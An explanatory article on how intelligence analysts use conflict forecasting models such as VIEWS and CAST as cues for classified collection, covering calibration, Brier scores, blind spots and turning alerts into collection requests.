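# Forecasting models as cues in intelligence analysis: how analysts check model outputs, combine them with classified evidence and learn where the models fail

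## Intelligence analysis, forecasting models and the difference between a cue and an answer

In intelligence work, a forecasting model is a computer program that estimates how likely a future event is, such as a coup in a certain country this year or an attack in a certain district next week. Developers typically train these models on records of past events and other data that anyone can obtain or buy, such as news reports, food prices and election dates. An intelligence service can pass on the model's number as its answer. It can also treat the number as a reason to look harder at the country or district, using satellites, intercepts and human sources, and leave the judgement to an analyst who has seen the results. This second use is called cueing. It is demanding because the analyst has to know what data the model uses and where it tends to be wrong.

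### From a question to a finished assessment

*AI and Expertise*, an essay on the CIA's website by Martin, a counterintelligence analyst who writes under a pen name, describes intelligence as work that decision-makers delegate. A policymaker cannot sit in on another country's foreign policy deliberations, and a military planner cannot inspect an enemy's missiles in person, so they have an intelligence service observe and interpret for them.

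Official accounts describe intelligence work as a cycle. The U.S. Intelligence Community's *How the IC Works* divides it into six steps (planning, collection, processing, analysis, dissemination and evaluation). British military doctrine, in the UK government's *Intelligence, Counter-intelligence and Security Support to Joint Operations*, has four (direction, collection, processing and dissemination). The two versions differ mainly in where one step ends and the next begins. Policymakers decide what they need to know, and officials turn those needs into requirements. In the British version, this first step also includes ranking the requirements and assigning collection assets to them. Collectors then gather material, which American officials call "raw intelligence" because nobody has yet examined it thoroughly. Specialists decode and translate it, prepare the images, and put reports from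 human sources into a usable form. Analysts weigh the processed material and write assessments for readers such as the US president, who receives them in the President's Daily Brief.

The intelligence cycle is less orderly in practice than in the diagram. Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024), in *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, a study that British intelligence bodies commissioned, note that all the stages can run at once, with constant communication between them. The part of the cycle that matters most for forecasting models is the loop in which analysts notice gaps in what they know and those gaps become requirements for more collection. A model's alert can feed into this loop by pointing to a place where something may be about to happen and where the service is not yet looking. *Spycraft and Intelligence in the AI Era* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*,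 goes further and proposes replacing the cycle with a real-time exchange in which collection, analysis and dissemination happen together.

Some intelligence products rely on a single kind of source. ODNI's *What is Intelligence?*, a primer from the office that oversees the US agencies, defines "all-source" products as those that draw on every available type of collection. An all-source analyst combines secret and open information into one assessment. Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation, which produces such assessments for government, compares analysis to fitting jigsaw pieces together, and assessment to understanding the whole picture despite missing pieces. Its sources include media outlets, think tanks, diplomats and academics as well as secret reporting. Analysts also have to keep their reasoning open to inspection. The UK government's *The Professional Development Framework for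 all-source intelligence assessment* says analysts should evaluate their sources and record them clearly enough for an audit.

A model's output is one more piece of evidence for the all-source analyst to weigh. Hughes and colleagues use the term "AI-enriched intelligence" for any insight that comes partly or wholly from machine learning, and they expect it to arrive at either the collection or the processing stage. In both cases, they make all-source staff responsible for comparing it with everything else the service holds on the question and for telling decision-makers about its limits.

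### Secret sources, and why there are never enough

Intelligence officers sort secret sources by how the material reaches them. Signals intelligence comes from intercepted communications, radar signals and other electronic emissions. Imagery comes from photography, radar and electro-optical sensors, often on satellites. Human intelligence comes from people, and according to ODNI, overt collectors such as military attachés and debriefers gather most of it. The American list also has separate categories for technical measurements of an object or event, geospatial analysis and open sources.

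Secret sources are scarce for different reasons. To intercept a conversation, a service needs access to the right channel and a linguist who can follow what the speakers mean. A target who suspects a tap will change phones. An imaging satellite can photograph only what lies within reach of its orbit, cloud hides the ground from ordinary cameras, and covering one district leaves less time for others. A case officer may spend years recruiting someone who knows about a single ministry or armed group, and every meeting puts that person at risk. This scarcity is why requirements are ranked at the start of the cycle.

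Open data are cheaper and broader than classified evidence. A model can go through the same indicators for every district in a country each week, which no team of analysts could do by reading. Hughes and colleagues similarly argue that AI in general can process far more material than people can, and that a service that declines to use it risks missing patterns. But a model built on open data usually lacks depth. If a militia commander gives an order by radio and nothing about it reaches the press, the model cannot register it.

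### One alert, read two ways

Suppose a model covers 500 districts and every Monday gives each one a probability of a deadly attack within seven days. (The figures here are invented.) Each number is a probabilistic forecast, a stated chance that a defined event will happen in a defined place and period. Past records show attacks in 2% of district-weeks. This is the base rate, meaning how often the event happens in the cases under consideration before anyone looks at specific evidence. One Monday the model gives a northern district 20%, and the software raises an alert.

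Twenty per cent is ten times the base rate, so the alert deserves attention, but the model still forecasts that an attack will probably not happen. If the model is well calibrated, which roughly means that events given 20% happen about 20% of the time, four out of five alerts like this one will be followed by a week without an attack.

A service that uses the model as an oracle accepts its output as the answer. It puts the 20% into the briefing unchecked, and someone may round it up to "an attack is likely". If the service uses the model as a cue, the output is a reason to look more closely. The analyst asks what would be different in the district if an attack were coming, and which sources could detect it. She might request imagery of the roads and ask whether anyone has intercepts from the area. A day later, her assessment could be well above or well below 20%, based on what she found.

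A closer look could change the estimate considerably, even when the model is right on average. Suppose the model gives a 20% chance of attack to each of 100 district-weeks, and attacks occur in 20 of them. Suppose also that in 25 of the 100 a commander has ordered his men to move, which only an intercept would reveal, and that attacks follow in 16 of those 25 but in only 4 of the other 75. An analyst with the intercepts can then distinguish cases with a 64% chance of attack from cases with a chance of about 5%, while the model gives them all 20%.

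Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, put this kind of gap into symbols. Let x be the information that the model sees, z the information that only the person sees, and y the outcome. A model trained on x and y alone can learn at best an average over the hidden information:

P(y | x) = Σ P(z | x) · P(y | x, z), with the sum running over the possible values of z.

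In the district example, that average is 0.25 × 0.64 + 0.75 × 0.053, or 0.20. More open data of the same kind will make the estimate of the average more precise, but cannot recover the 64% and 5% that were averaged.

Intelligence work differs from this set-up in one way that favours cueing. In the mathematics, the person already has z. An analyst responsible for 500 districts lacks it for most of them, because nobody has assigned a satellite or a linguist to them. The alert helps her decide where to collect it.

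### Three ways to divide the work

Nalisnick and colleagues distinguish three basic arrangements for a person and a model who face the same prediction task. The most common is assistance, where the person sees the model's output before deciding, as when a radiologist consults image-analysis software before reading a scan. In combination, the person and the model each make a prediction, and a fixed rule merges the two. Astronomers have identified supernovae this way, by combining classifications from volunteers and a neural network. In delegation, software sends each case to either the person or the model, and whichever receives it decides alone. Many online platforms moderate content this way, with a model removing obvious violations and people handling the doubtful ones.

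A simple rule, which the paper credits to Kerrigan and colleagues, combines the model's forecast with the analyst's call. It multiplies the model's probability for each outcome by how often the analyst has made the same call when that outcome occurred, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. Suppose the model gives a 20% chance of an attack in the northern district and the analyst predicts one. Her record shows that she made the same call before 60% of real attacks and before 10% of quiet weeks. The rule gives 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.12 for an attack and 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.08 for a quiet week, so the merged probability of an attack is 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.08), or 60%. The rule uses only her verdict, so a call counts the same whether she is nearly certain or wavering. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that under fairly general conditions the merged forecast loses some of what the person knew.

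Delegation has a more serious problem when the person has secret information. The software that assigns cases should choose the person whenever she is more likely than the model to be right, but it has to choose using x without z. In the district example, the model's best single guess is "no attack", which is right 80% of the time. An analyst with intercept coverage, who predicts an attack when she hears the order and a quiet week when she does not, is right 87% of the time. Suppose she is right only 70% of the time without coverage, and has coverage half the time. Her average is then 78.5%, so the software assigns all these cases to the model, including those where she has coverage and would have done better. Nalisnick and colleagues show that some such loss is unavoidable whenever the hidden information changes who the better predictor is. Their calculation also counts all wrong answers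 equally, while few intelligence services would consider a missed attack and a false alarm equally serious.

Cueing is a slightly unusual form of assistance. The radiologist's software directly informs her diagnosis, whereas a cue first helps the analyst decide where to collect new evidence, which then informs the judgement. This lets the analyst use information that the model never had, without anyone having to write a rule for it in advance. It does not guarantee better results. Nalisnick and colleagues cite an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which a more accurate model made the human-AI team perform worse. Nalisnick and colleagues' own tests used everyday photographs and images of skin lesions, with simulated people standing in for experts in the skin-lesion tests. Their mathematics should apply to intelligence as far as its assumptions hold there, but the tests do not show how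 intelligence analysts behave.

Cueing can also turn into delegation without anyone deciding that it should. On the Monday in question, the model raised no alert for 499 districts. If analysts look only at districts with alerts, they are treating the absence of an alert as the answer for the other 499, and the service is using the model as an oracle.

### Where agencies stand in 2026

Most of the recent public news about AI in intelligence analysis is about tools other than forecasting models. On 9 April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said in a speech in Washington that the agency would build AI "coworkers" into its analytic platforms. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), these would help to draft key judgements, edit for clarity and check drafts against the agency's tradecraft standards. They would also triage material and flag trends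 for analysts to review. Politico's *CIA is trusting AI to help analyze* (2026) reports that Ellis expected them "within the next couple of years" and described them as a classified version of generative AI. He also said that the CIA had more than 300 AI projects in 2025, and that within a decade its officers would manage teams of AI agents.

Ellis also announced that the CIA had recently used AI to produce an intelligence report for the first time. It is unclear how much of the work the AI did. Politico calls the report autonomous, and Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) makes a similar claim in its title. SCSP, which hosted the speech, describes it as "AI-assisted" in *AI+Intelligence Summit*. None of these accounts gives the report's subject or explains how it was reviewed, so the report is weak evidence that a machine can do an all-source analyst's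 job.

Adoption has advanced since April. ExecutiveBiz's *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (2026), a trade publication's overview, reports that a presidential memorandum in June ordered the agencies to buy AI faster, and that the National Security Agency plans a new mission centre for it. The CIA's director, Ratcliffe (2026), said in *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit* that the agency would not wait for a risk-free approach, but that good intelligence would always require human judgement. MeriTalk's *CIA Seeks More Technical Workforce for China Tech Race* reports that by 8 September Ellis was saying that advanced models were already reaching officers.

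Drafting tools of this sort produce text, while a forecasting model produces a probability for a specified event, place and period. After a few hundred forecasts, an analyst can compare how often the events happened with the stated probabilities. To check a drafted paragraph, a reader has to test each claim against the sources, and fluent prose makes it tempting to skip that work. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), another article in *Studies in Intelligence*, warns that AI-written assessments sound authoritative and that analysts may give them too much weight.

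The difference between the two kinds of tool depends more on how analysts use them than on the technology. When a "coworker" flags a trend for an analyst to review, it gives a cue, even if it does so in a sentence with no number. If someone asks a language model for the probability of an attack in the northern district next week, the reply is a forecast, and the analyst needs to know how often the model's earlier forecasts came true.

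## What a model's probability means and where it is unreliable

To judge a model by its past forecasts, an analyst needs to know what the developers counted as an attack and where their records came from. Intelligence services seldom publish these details about their own models, but the teams behind two public conflict-forecasting systems do.

### From event records to a ranked list

The Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS) is a joint project of the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University. It forecasts deaths in state-based conflicts, in which at least one side is a government. According to PRIO's *VIEWS* project page, it publishes new forecasts monthly, up to 36 months ahead. The Conflict Alert System (CAST) comes from Armed Conflict Location & Event Data (ACLED), an organisation that records political violence around the world. ACLED's *CAST methodology* describes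 the process in enough detail to follow from start to finish.

ACLED starts with its own event records, each describing a battle, an explosion or other remote attack, or an act of violence against civilians. A battle counts even if nobody died. The software adds up the events in each province for every four-week period since January 2018, producing a table with one row for each province and period. The model predicts the number of events in a later period.

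The table's other columns hold the features, the facts the model may use to make its prediction. Many features, such as the number of recent battles, violence in neighbouring provinces and the types of armed group involved, come from the same event records. Others describe conditions that change slowly, including population, infant mortality and political institutions.

In training, an algorithm searches the historical rows for combinations of features that preceded violence. CAST uses gradient boosting, a method based on decision trees. A decision tree sorts cases with a series of yes-or-no questions (did the province have more than five battles last month?) and assigns a number to each resulting group. Boosting adds trees one at a time, and each new tree corrects some of the error left by the earlier ones. Forecasts for the provinces may not add up to the forecast for the country, so a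 further step adjusts them until they do. ACLED also publishes a high and a low figure for each forecast. To set them, it simulates how the model would have performed in the past and makes the range wide enough to cover a chosen share of the errors, such as 95%.

CAST therefore produces an expected number of events, not a probability. Early VIEWS forecasts covered only whether violence would pass a certain threshold. *Technical report presenting the new prediction model* (VIEWS developers, 2022) describes the move to predicting the number of deaths. To turn a count into a probability, developers need the model's full spread of possible outcomes. In *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge*, Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2024) invited teams to submit between 15 and 1,000 possible death counts for each place and month. If 50 out of 1,000 are above zero, the model's probability of at least one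 death is 5%.

Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2025), in the journal version of the same article, warn that an average can hide this spread. For example, a 1% chance of 120 deaths and a 60% chance of two deaths both give an average of 1.2 deaths, but an early-warning team would treat them differently.

The final step is to sort the places. PRIO's (2025) ranking of expected battle deaths in 2026 is headed by Ukraine (28,300), Palestine/Israel (7,700) and Sudan (4,300). Such a ranking puts well-known wars at the top, so an analyst deciding where to look next may learn more from changes. The CAST dashboard shows each forecast beside the recent average for the same place, so a province that normally has no violence stands out if its forecast rises to four events.

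### Checking probabilities against events

The Brier score is a common measure of how good a set of probabilities was. For each forecast, take the stated probability p and subtract the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Then square the difference and average over all N forecasts:

BS = (1/N) Σ (p − o)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

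Suppose a model gives a 30% chance of attack on 400 occasions, and an attack follows on 120 of them. Its Brier score is (120 × 0.7² + 280 × 0.3²) / 400, or 0.21. Since 120 is 30% of 400, the model looks perfectly calibrated.

To see what the 0.21 consists of, put all forecasts with the same stated probability into one group. Let group k contain nₖ forecasts of pₖ, let fₖ be the share of them that came true, and let f be the share of all forecasts that came true. The score then splits into three parts:

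BS = Σ (nₖ/N)(pₖ − fₖ)² − Σ (nₖ/N)(fₖ − f)² + f(1 − f)

The first sum, reliability, measures how far the stated probabilities are from the observed frequencies, so lower is better despite the name. The second sum, resolution, grows when the model separates cases where events are common from cases where they are rare. It is subtracted, so more resolution improves the score. The last term, uncertainty, depends only on how often events occur, so no forecaster can change it.

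All 400 forecasts are in one group, so reliability and resolution are both zero, and uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The model therefore did no better or worse than forecasting the base rate every time.

Now suppose that half of the forecasts were for cities and half for the countryside.

| Cases | Forecasts | Stated probability | Attacks | Observed frequency | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
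| All | 400 | 30% | 120 | 30% | 0.21 |
| Cities | 200 | 30% | 80 | 40% | 0.25 |
| Countryside | 200 | 30% | 40 | 20% | 0.17 |

The model's forecast is ten percentage points too low in cities and ten points too high in the countryside, and the two errors cancel out in the total. If its forecasts had been 40% for cities and 20% for the countryside, its Brier score would have been 0.20, and all of the improvement would have come from resolution.

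In the last column of the table, the countryside has a better Brier score than the cities, even though the model's probability is equally far off in both. Attacks are rarer in the countryside, which lowers the score's uncertainty term. An analyst looking for regions where the model is weak should therefore compare stated probabilities with observed frequencies rather than rely on raw Brier scores.

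Nalisnick and colleagues build this dependence on grouping into their definition of calibration. Let Φ be a rule that sorts cases into groups. A model f is calibrated with respect to Φ if its stated probability equals the frequency of the event within each group:

f(x) = P(y | Φ(x))

A model can pass the test by always stating the base rate if Φ puts every case into the same group, but it has to state the true probability of every case if Φ puts each distinct case into its own group. Most useful tests fall between these extremes. A service cannot check every possible grouping, so it has to start with those where its analysts have some reason to suspect the model is unreliable.

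### Reliability diagrams and recalibration

A reliability diagram plots stated probability on the horizontal axis and observed frequency on the vertical axis, with each point representing a group of forecasts. Forecasts on the diagonal are well calibrated. Events happened less often than forecast for points below the diagonal, and more often for points above it. Plotted together, the 400 forecasts produce a single point on the diagonal at 30%. If the analyst plots the forecasts for cities and countryside separately, one point rises to an observed frequency of 40% and the other falls to 20%.

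If a model's errors follow a regular pattern, developers can correct the numbers afterwards, which is called recalibration. When only 60% of a model's forecasts of 80% have come true, the simplest correction is to read 80% as 60%. Developers often fit a smooth curve, since there may be few past forecasts at any one level. One common curve works on odds:

q / (1 − q) = a × [p / (1 − p)]ᵇ

Here p is the stated probability, q is the corrected one, and the developers choose a and b to fit past outcomes. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, a forecast of 80% (odds of 4 to 1) becomes 67% (odds of 2 to 1), and a forecast of 20% becomes 33%. These values would suit a model whose high forecasts are too high and whose low forecasts are too low.

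A recalibration curve of this kind leaves the order of the cases unchanged as long as b is positive, so it cannot improve a ranked list. It also doesn't correct the 400 forecasts, because it leaves them at 30%. To correct those, someone has to notice that cities and countryside differ and fit a separate correction for each. Any correction also assumes that the model's future errors will resemble its past ones.

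### The problem of few events

Deadly conflict is rare in most places and months. In the data for the VIEWS competition, Hegre and colleagues found no deaths in 87% of country-months. When they divided the map into squares about 55 km across, 99% of square-months had none.

Such rarity makes overall scores hard to interpret. In the earlier example of 500 districts, attacks occur in 2% of district-weeks, which means 26,000 forecasts and 520 attacks over a year. Always forecasting 0% gives a Brier score of 0.0200, which looks excellent, and always forecasting 2% gives 0.0196. A well-calibrated model might give 20% to 1,000 of the district-weeks, where 200 attacks follow, and about 1.3% to the rest. It would then have flagged more than a third of the year's attacks in less than 4% of the district-weeks, which would be valuable to anyone assigning satellites. Yet its Brier score would be 0.0183,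 only about 7% better than always forecasting the base rate.

Having few events also makes it hard to find the regions where a model is weak. If a calibrated model makes 20 forecasts of 30%, anything from two to ten events would be unsurprising, so a reliability diagram could show an observed frequency between 10% and 50% by chance. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap between cities and countryside with 200 forecasts in each group, but it would be a plausible one with 20. Even 200 forecasts can provide less evidence than they appear to, because violent weeks cluster together, and fifty weekly forecasts during one offensive are closer to one independent test than to fifty.

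Analysts can pool several years or countries to get more cases, but pooling can hide the differences they are looking for. They can also split the data in more ways, but if they try 40 splits and accept any result that chance would produce one time in 20, they should expect about two false discoveries. Hegre and colleagues note that scores vary considerably from year to year, so they asked for forecasts for the six years from 2018 to 2023 as well as for the year starting in July 2024, which was then still in the future.

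### How accurate the public systems are

PRIO reports that VIEWS correctly predicted seven of the ten deadliest countries in 2024 and six of the ten in 2023. Some of this success is easy to achieve, because major wars tend to last for years and a list of the previous year's deadliest countries would also get several right.

ACLED publishes monthly comparisons of CAST's forecasts with the events it recorded. Among countries with at least 20 violent events, four were within 5% of the forecast for March 2025 (ACLED, 2025), and six were for April, according to the following report (ACLED, 2025). Most of the largest errors were underestimates. Forecasts for Ukraine and Palestine were much too low in both months, while those for Sudan and Syria were too high in April.

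Comparing a model with a simple rule is more informative. The VIEWS team made several such rules, which it calls "conflictology". *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (2025) describes the basic version, which takes a place's death counts from the latest 12 months of data and treats them as the possible outcomes for every month of the coming year. Another version adds the counts from neighbouring squares. Neither involves any learning. Yet conflictology led all the competing teams at both the country and the local level in PRIO's standings of February 2025, partway through the competition's live test.

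Newer models may do better. In *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)*, Iacus, Qi and colleagues (2025) tested their model against VIEWS on the year from August 2024 to July 2025. At the local level, their model's forecasts accounted for 58% of the variation in death counts on average, against 17% for VIEWS. But the two models' typical errors were almost identical eight months ahead. The test also put VIEWS at a slight disadvantage, because the death counts included fighting between non-state groups and massacres of civilians, while VIEWS forecasts only state-based conflict.

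### Language models as forecasters

Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes language-model forecasting systems that split a question into parts, have several models research them, and let the models debate the answer. These systems don't need a table of features, so they can attempt one-off questions that CAST doesn't cover.

Early results on forecasting conflict were poor. *Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?* (2025) tested whether GPT-4, now an old model, could predict whether conflict in a country would escalate, de-escalate, stay stable or be absent in the next month. Accuracy ranged from 17% in Somalia to 75% in Sudan. The Sudan figure probably overstates GPT-4's skill, because its precision there, averaged over the four labels, was only 19%. That is a quarter of its accuracy, which is what would happen if it gave the same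 label every month. Accuracy also depended on the form of the question. In Somalia, it rose to 83% when the researchers derived the trend from GPT-4's predicted number of deaths.

General forecasting ability has since improved quickly. The main benchmark is the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with the public and with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Epoch AI notes that some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets and others from databases, including ACLED's. In an earlier round, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* gave the best model, GPT-4.5, a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). By July 2026, the leading systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have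 likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, though the institute does not claim that the systems are better.

Tournament results are consistent with this. In February 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI and projected that they would stay ahead until mid-2027. Hindustan Times reports that on 5 September an AI won the platform's seasonal cup for the first time, and that other AIs came second and fifth.

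The claim of parity has critics. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores come from a single round in 2024, while the AI systems keep improving and answering new questions. Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells human forecasts, but the institute itself plans a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* adds that the questions with known answers are mostly short-term and tend to be drawn from databases. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous forum analysis, found that no entrant had clearly beaten the market prices it received with the questions. This may be the most important objection for an intelligence service, because questions about secret troop movements rarely have a market price to copy.

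Language models have weaknesses of their own. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, reports that the systems cannot read some web pages and are sometimes too confident. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions in a Forecasting Research Institute test about a year earlier. Policymakers ask many conditional questions, such as whether a neighbour will attack if a peacekeeping force leaves.

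Testing a language model on past events is risky too, because its training text may contain the outcome. *AI forecasting in 2026* points out that several papers claiming to beat superforecasters relied on questions whose answers were already known. CAST and VIEWS repeat the same type of forecast for the same places, which makes it easier to build a record for each kind of case. ForecastBench's overall score covers many subjects, so a good score could hide poor forecasts of armed attacks, just as the total across 400 forecasts hid the difference between cities and countryside.

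### Old wars, new wars and changed conditions

Conflict models generally predict continuing wars better than new ones. According to PRIO's *The Results of a Prediction Competition*, conflicts tend to recur in the same places and cluster geographically, so recent violence nearby is a strong predictor. Iacus and colleagues found that recent violence and its spread from neighbouring areas mattered most in their model, while slowly changing conditions contributed little to short-term forecasts.

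Models have very little evidence to use in places with no recent violence. Hegre and colleagues write that even very sophisticated models tend to miss outbreaks of conflict in peaceful places. In the competition before theirs, teams had to predict changes in the number of deaths, and most entries scored worse than a forecast of no change. To detect early tensions, some teams add other evidence, such as the topics of news reports. But for now, a low probability in a quiet district is weak evidence that the district will stay quiet. This is a problem for intelligence services, because a warning is most useful where nobody expects trouble.

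Around existing wars, a model can instead predict violence in too many places. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) examined VIEWS forecasts for the border between Kenya and Somalia in the first half of 2023. VIEWS predicted more than seven deaths in each of 19 map squares, but only seven squares had that many. It had spread the previous year's violence into the surrounding area. A service that sent a drone to each of the 19 squares would have found that much violence in at most seven. The example may not be typical, because it covers a single border region and comes from a paper presenting a rival model, ShapeFinder, which predicted eight such squares.

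Conditions can also change after training. The VIEWS competition gave teams training data from 1990 to 2017, when most of the world's conflicts were civil wars. Homeland Security News Wire's *Conflicts Between States Highest Level Since World War II* reports that there were eight conflicts between states in 2025, twice as many as the year before and the most since 1946. A model trained mainly on civil wars may be badly calibrated for conflicts between states, and a handful of cases a year is too few to measure how far off its probabilities are.

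Sometimes a model forecasts something other than what the reader has in mind. Geo News' *World conflicts hit peak in 2025* (2026) reports that deaths in attacks aimed at civilians rose from 14,200 in 2024 to nearly 76,500 in 2025, and that the siege and massacres in the Sudanese city of El-Fasher killed an estimated 60,000 people. VIEWS does not forecast such killings. PRIO's figure of 4,300 deaths in Sudan in 2026 covers only state-based fighting, so an analyst who passed it on as the expected death toll would seriously mislead the reader.

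### Blind spots that a test cannot find

Analysts can find where a model forecasts poorly by comparing its forecasts with outcomes, but this may miss the model's blind spots because the outcome data can have the same gaps as the model's inputs.

Suppose attacks occur in 20% of weeks in both a coastal district and a mountain district. Journalists report nine out of ten attacks on the coast, but only one in five in the mountains, where there are few roads and no mobile network. Ignoring false reports, the frequency in the records is

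P(recorded attack) = P(attack) × P(report | attack)

This gives 18% for the coast and 4% for the mountains, and a model trained on the records will learn those numbers. When its developers test it on the following year's records, they find attacks in the same percentages of weeks, so the reliability diagram looks perfect. Splitting the results by district exposed the problem with cities and countryside, but it does not expose this one.

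CAST is exposed to this problem because many of its features come from the same ACLED records as the outcomes it predicts. Missing data can also be confused with an absence of violence. Iacus and colleagues fill gaps in their features from other months where they can and set the rest to zero, so a missing count of past deaths can look the same as a count from a quiet month.

To find such a blind spot, a service needs a second record of outcomes that does not depend on the first, such as hospital admissions, images of burned villages or its own classified reports. Comparing the two records can also give a rough estimate of the total, including attacks missing from both. Say the press reports four attacks in the mountains over 100 weeks, intercepts reveal ten, and two attacks are on both lists. The intercepts then caught half of the attacks in the press, and if they also caught half of all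 attacks, the true number is about 20. This works only if the two sources miss attacks independently. If journalists and intercept operators lack access to the same valleys, the estimate will be too low. Services also collect more where they expect trouble, so their own records are less complete in places where the model predicts little violence.

A model can also fail because an adversary deceives it. A commander who knows that analysts watch troop movements and radio traffic can use couriers and move his men in small groups. He can also create false signs of an attack somewhere else. ACLED's list of features is public, so an adversary can see what its model uses, and a system that reads the news could pick up planted stories. The usual statistics are of limited help against deception because they are reliable only if future cases resemble past ones. An adversary can leave a model's good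 record intact for years before deceiving it in a crucial case.

### When a warning prevents the attack

Acting on a correct warning can make a model's record look worse. Suppose a model forecasts a 20% chance of an attack in each of 100 district-weeks, and 20 attacks would occur if nobody intervened. The army sends patrols to 80 of those district-weeks, where 16 of the attacks are planned, and the patrols prevent half of them. The records then show 12 attacks instead of 20, which makes the model's forecasts look too high.

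If developers recalibrate on these records, they will lower a 20% forecast to 12%. The army may then send fewer patrols, and the attacks will return. Removing the cases with patrols from the test does not solve the problem. Commanders send patrols where they think the danger is greatest, so the remaining cases are likely to be safer than average.

A service can reduce the confusion by recording what anyone did after each warning. If a warning led only to a satellite pass, it probably did not change the outcome, and analysts can score it normally. If it led to patrols or arrests, they should look for separate evidence that an attack was under way, such as captured orders. Without such evidence, they should record the case as unknown, so that the model's supporters cannot explain away false alarms as successes.

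It is uncertain how much prevention distorts the public models' scores. Hegre and colleagues think governments and aid agencies can more realistically use forecasts to soften a conflict's effects than to prevent it, which suggests the distortion is small. It could be much larger for a tactical model whose alerts reach soldiers within hours.

### Keeping a record of weaknesses

Analysts who use a model need a written record of its known weaknesses, for their own work and for training new colleagues. Each entry should describe the kind of case precisely enough for someone to recognise it, and give the direction and size of the error. It should also give the evidence, including the number of cases, and the date. For the 400 forecasts, an entry could read "In the countryside, forecasts of 30% were ten points too high, based on 200 forecasts and 40 attacks", followed by the period they cover.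 An entry that says only "unreliable in rural areas" is too vague to use.

The public evidence on VIEWS and CAST would support entries like these:

| Model and kind of case | Direction and size of error | Evidence | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIEWS: areas next to active fighting | Too high: 19 squares forecast to have more than seven deaths, 7 observed | *The geometry of conflict*; one border region, paper presents a rival model | January to June 2023 |
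| CAST: Ukraine and Palestine | Too low: among the five largest misses in both months | ACLED; two monthly reports | March and April 2025 |
| Conflict models in general: outbreaks in peaceful places | Too low: size needs a separate test for each model | Hegre and colleagues; results of an earlier competition | Published 2025 |
| VIEWS: massacres of civilians | Not part of the forecast: about 60,000 deaths in El-Fasher | Geo News; estimate of deaths | 2025 |

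Outside reviews can add entries to the record. For CAST, *Model Report* (2024) summarises the findings of a peer review. The record should also include suspected blind spots, even though nobody can yet say how large the error is. Each such entry should include the reason analysts suspect a problem and the independent source that could confirm it.

The date matters because models change. PRIO's forecasts for 2026 come from a version called "fatalities003", and an error in an earlier version may have disappeared or worsened. Each entry should name the version that analysts tested, and someone should repeat the test when the developers retrain the model or the conflict changes.

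## Deciding when an alert should direct classified collection

When the alert for the northern district arrives on Monday, the analyst can use the record of the model's weaknesses to decide whether the 20% forecast justifies any collection. If it does, she has to turn it into a question that a sensor or a human source could answer, and her request then competes with everyone else's. Published military doctrine covers the handling of requests in detail, but its rules are mainly for cases where a sensor has already detected something, so a forecast needs some extra steps.

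### From the alert to a recorded decision

The analyst starts with the data behind the alert. If a new radio station has begun covering the district, recorded incidents can double without any change in the violence. The software may have counted one clash twice because two newspapers reported it, or placed it in the wrong town because two towns share a name. A fault like this removes the reason for the alert, but it doesn't show that the district is safe. Until someone corrects the data and reruns the model, the best estimate is roughly the base rate of 2%.

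She then checks the record of weaknesses to see whether the model's forecasts in similar cases were too high or too low. If the district borders an area of active fighting and the model's forecasts for such places have been too high, the real chance may be closer to 10%, and she might wait a week. In a peaceful district, where models tend to miss outbreaks, even a rise to 5% could be worth investigating.

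Satellite images can't directly show whether an attack is coming, so the analyst needs a visible sign that would probably be there if one were coming and probably absent if not, such as more than ten trucks at the militia's depot between Tuesday and Thursday. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Intelligence, Surveillance and Reconnaissance* (2023), a doctrine note that the ministry calls exploratory, states that a request needs a clear outcome and tight limits on the time, place and part of the electromagnetic spectrum to observe. Collection staff send back requests that are vague or unrealistic.

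She should also work out beforehand how each possible answer would change her assessment. If she would write the same assessment whether the depot held two trucks or twenty, she has no reason to count them. So the alerts with the highest probabilities should not always get collection first. When a model forecasts a 95% chance of more fighting in a front-line district, a photograph would do little to change her assessment.

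Collection staff check whether an earlier mission has answered the question or a planned one will. If another headquarters has asked for the same thing, they merge the two requests. They rank the remaining requests by the commander's priorities and match them to sensors. The UK Ministry of Defence wants requests to describe the result needed and leave the choice of sensor to the specialists, because a request for a specific drone can't be met if that drone is unavailable.

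The choice of collection method depends on which detectable signs the target produces. In the ministry's example, a tank is visible to a camera, gives off heat and may carry radios. One type of radar can detect it while it moves, and another can produce an image of it when it stands still. A militia that uses pickup trucks and couriers produces fewer signs. The specialists also consider whether the target might notice the collection and whether that could make the situation worse.

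Doctrine on "tip and cue" describes how a detection by one source can direct another. In tipping, a unit broadcasts a detection to every unit that might be interested, and nobody has to act on it. In cueing, one sensor guides another, usually with a time limit and under an agreement made before the mission, which the ministry calls a contract. In one of its examples, an aircraft's radar picks up moving vehicles. The crew warns a protected site of anything that comes within 5 km, and a second aircraft investigates with a video camera.

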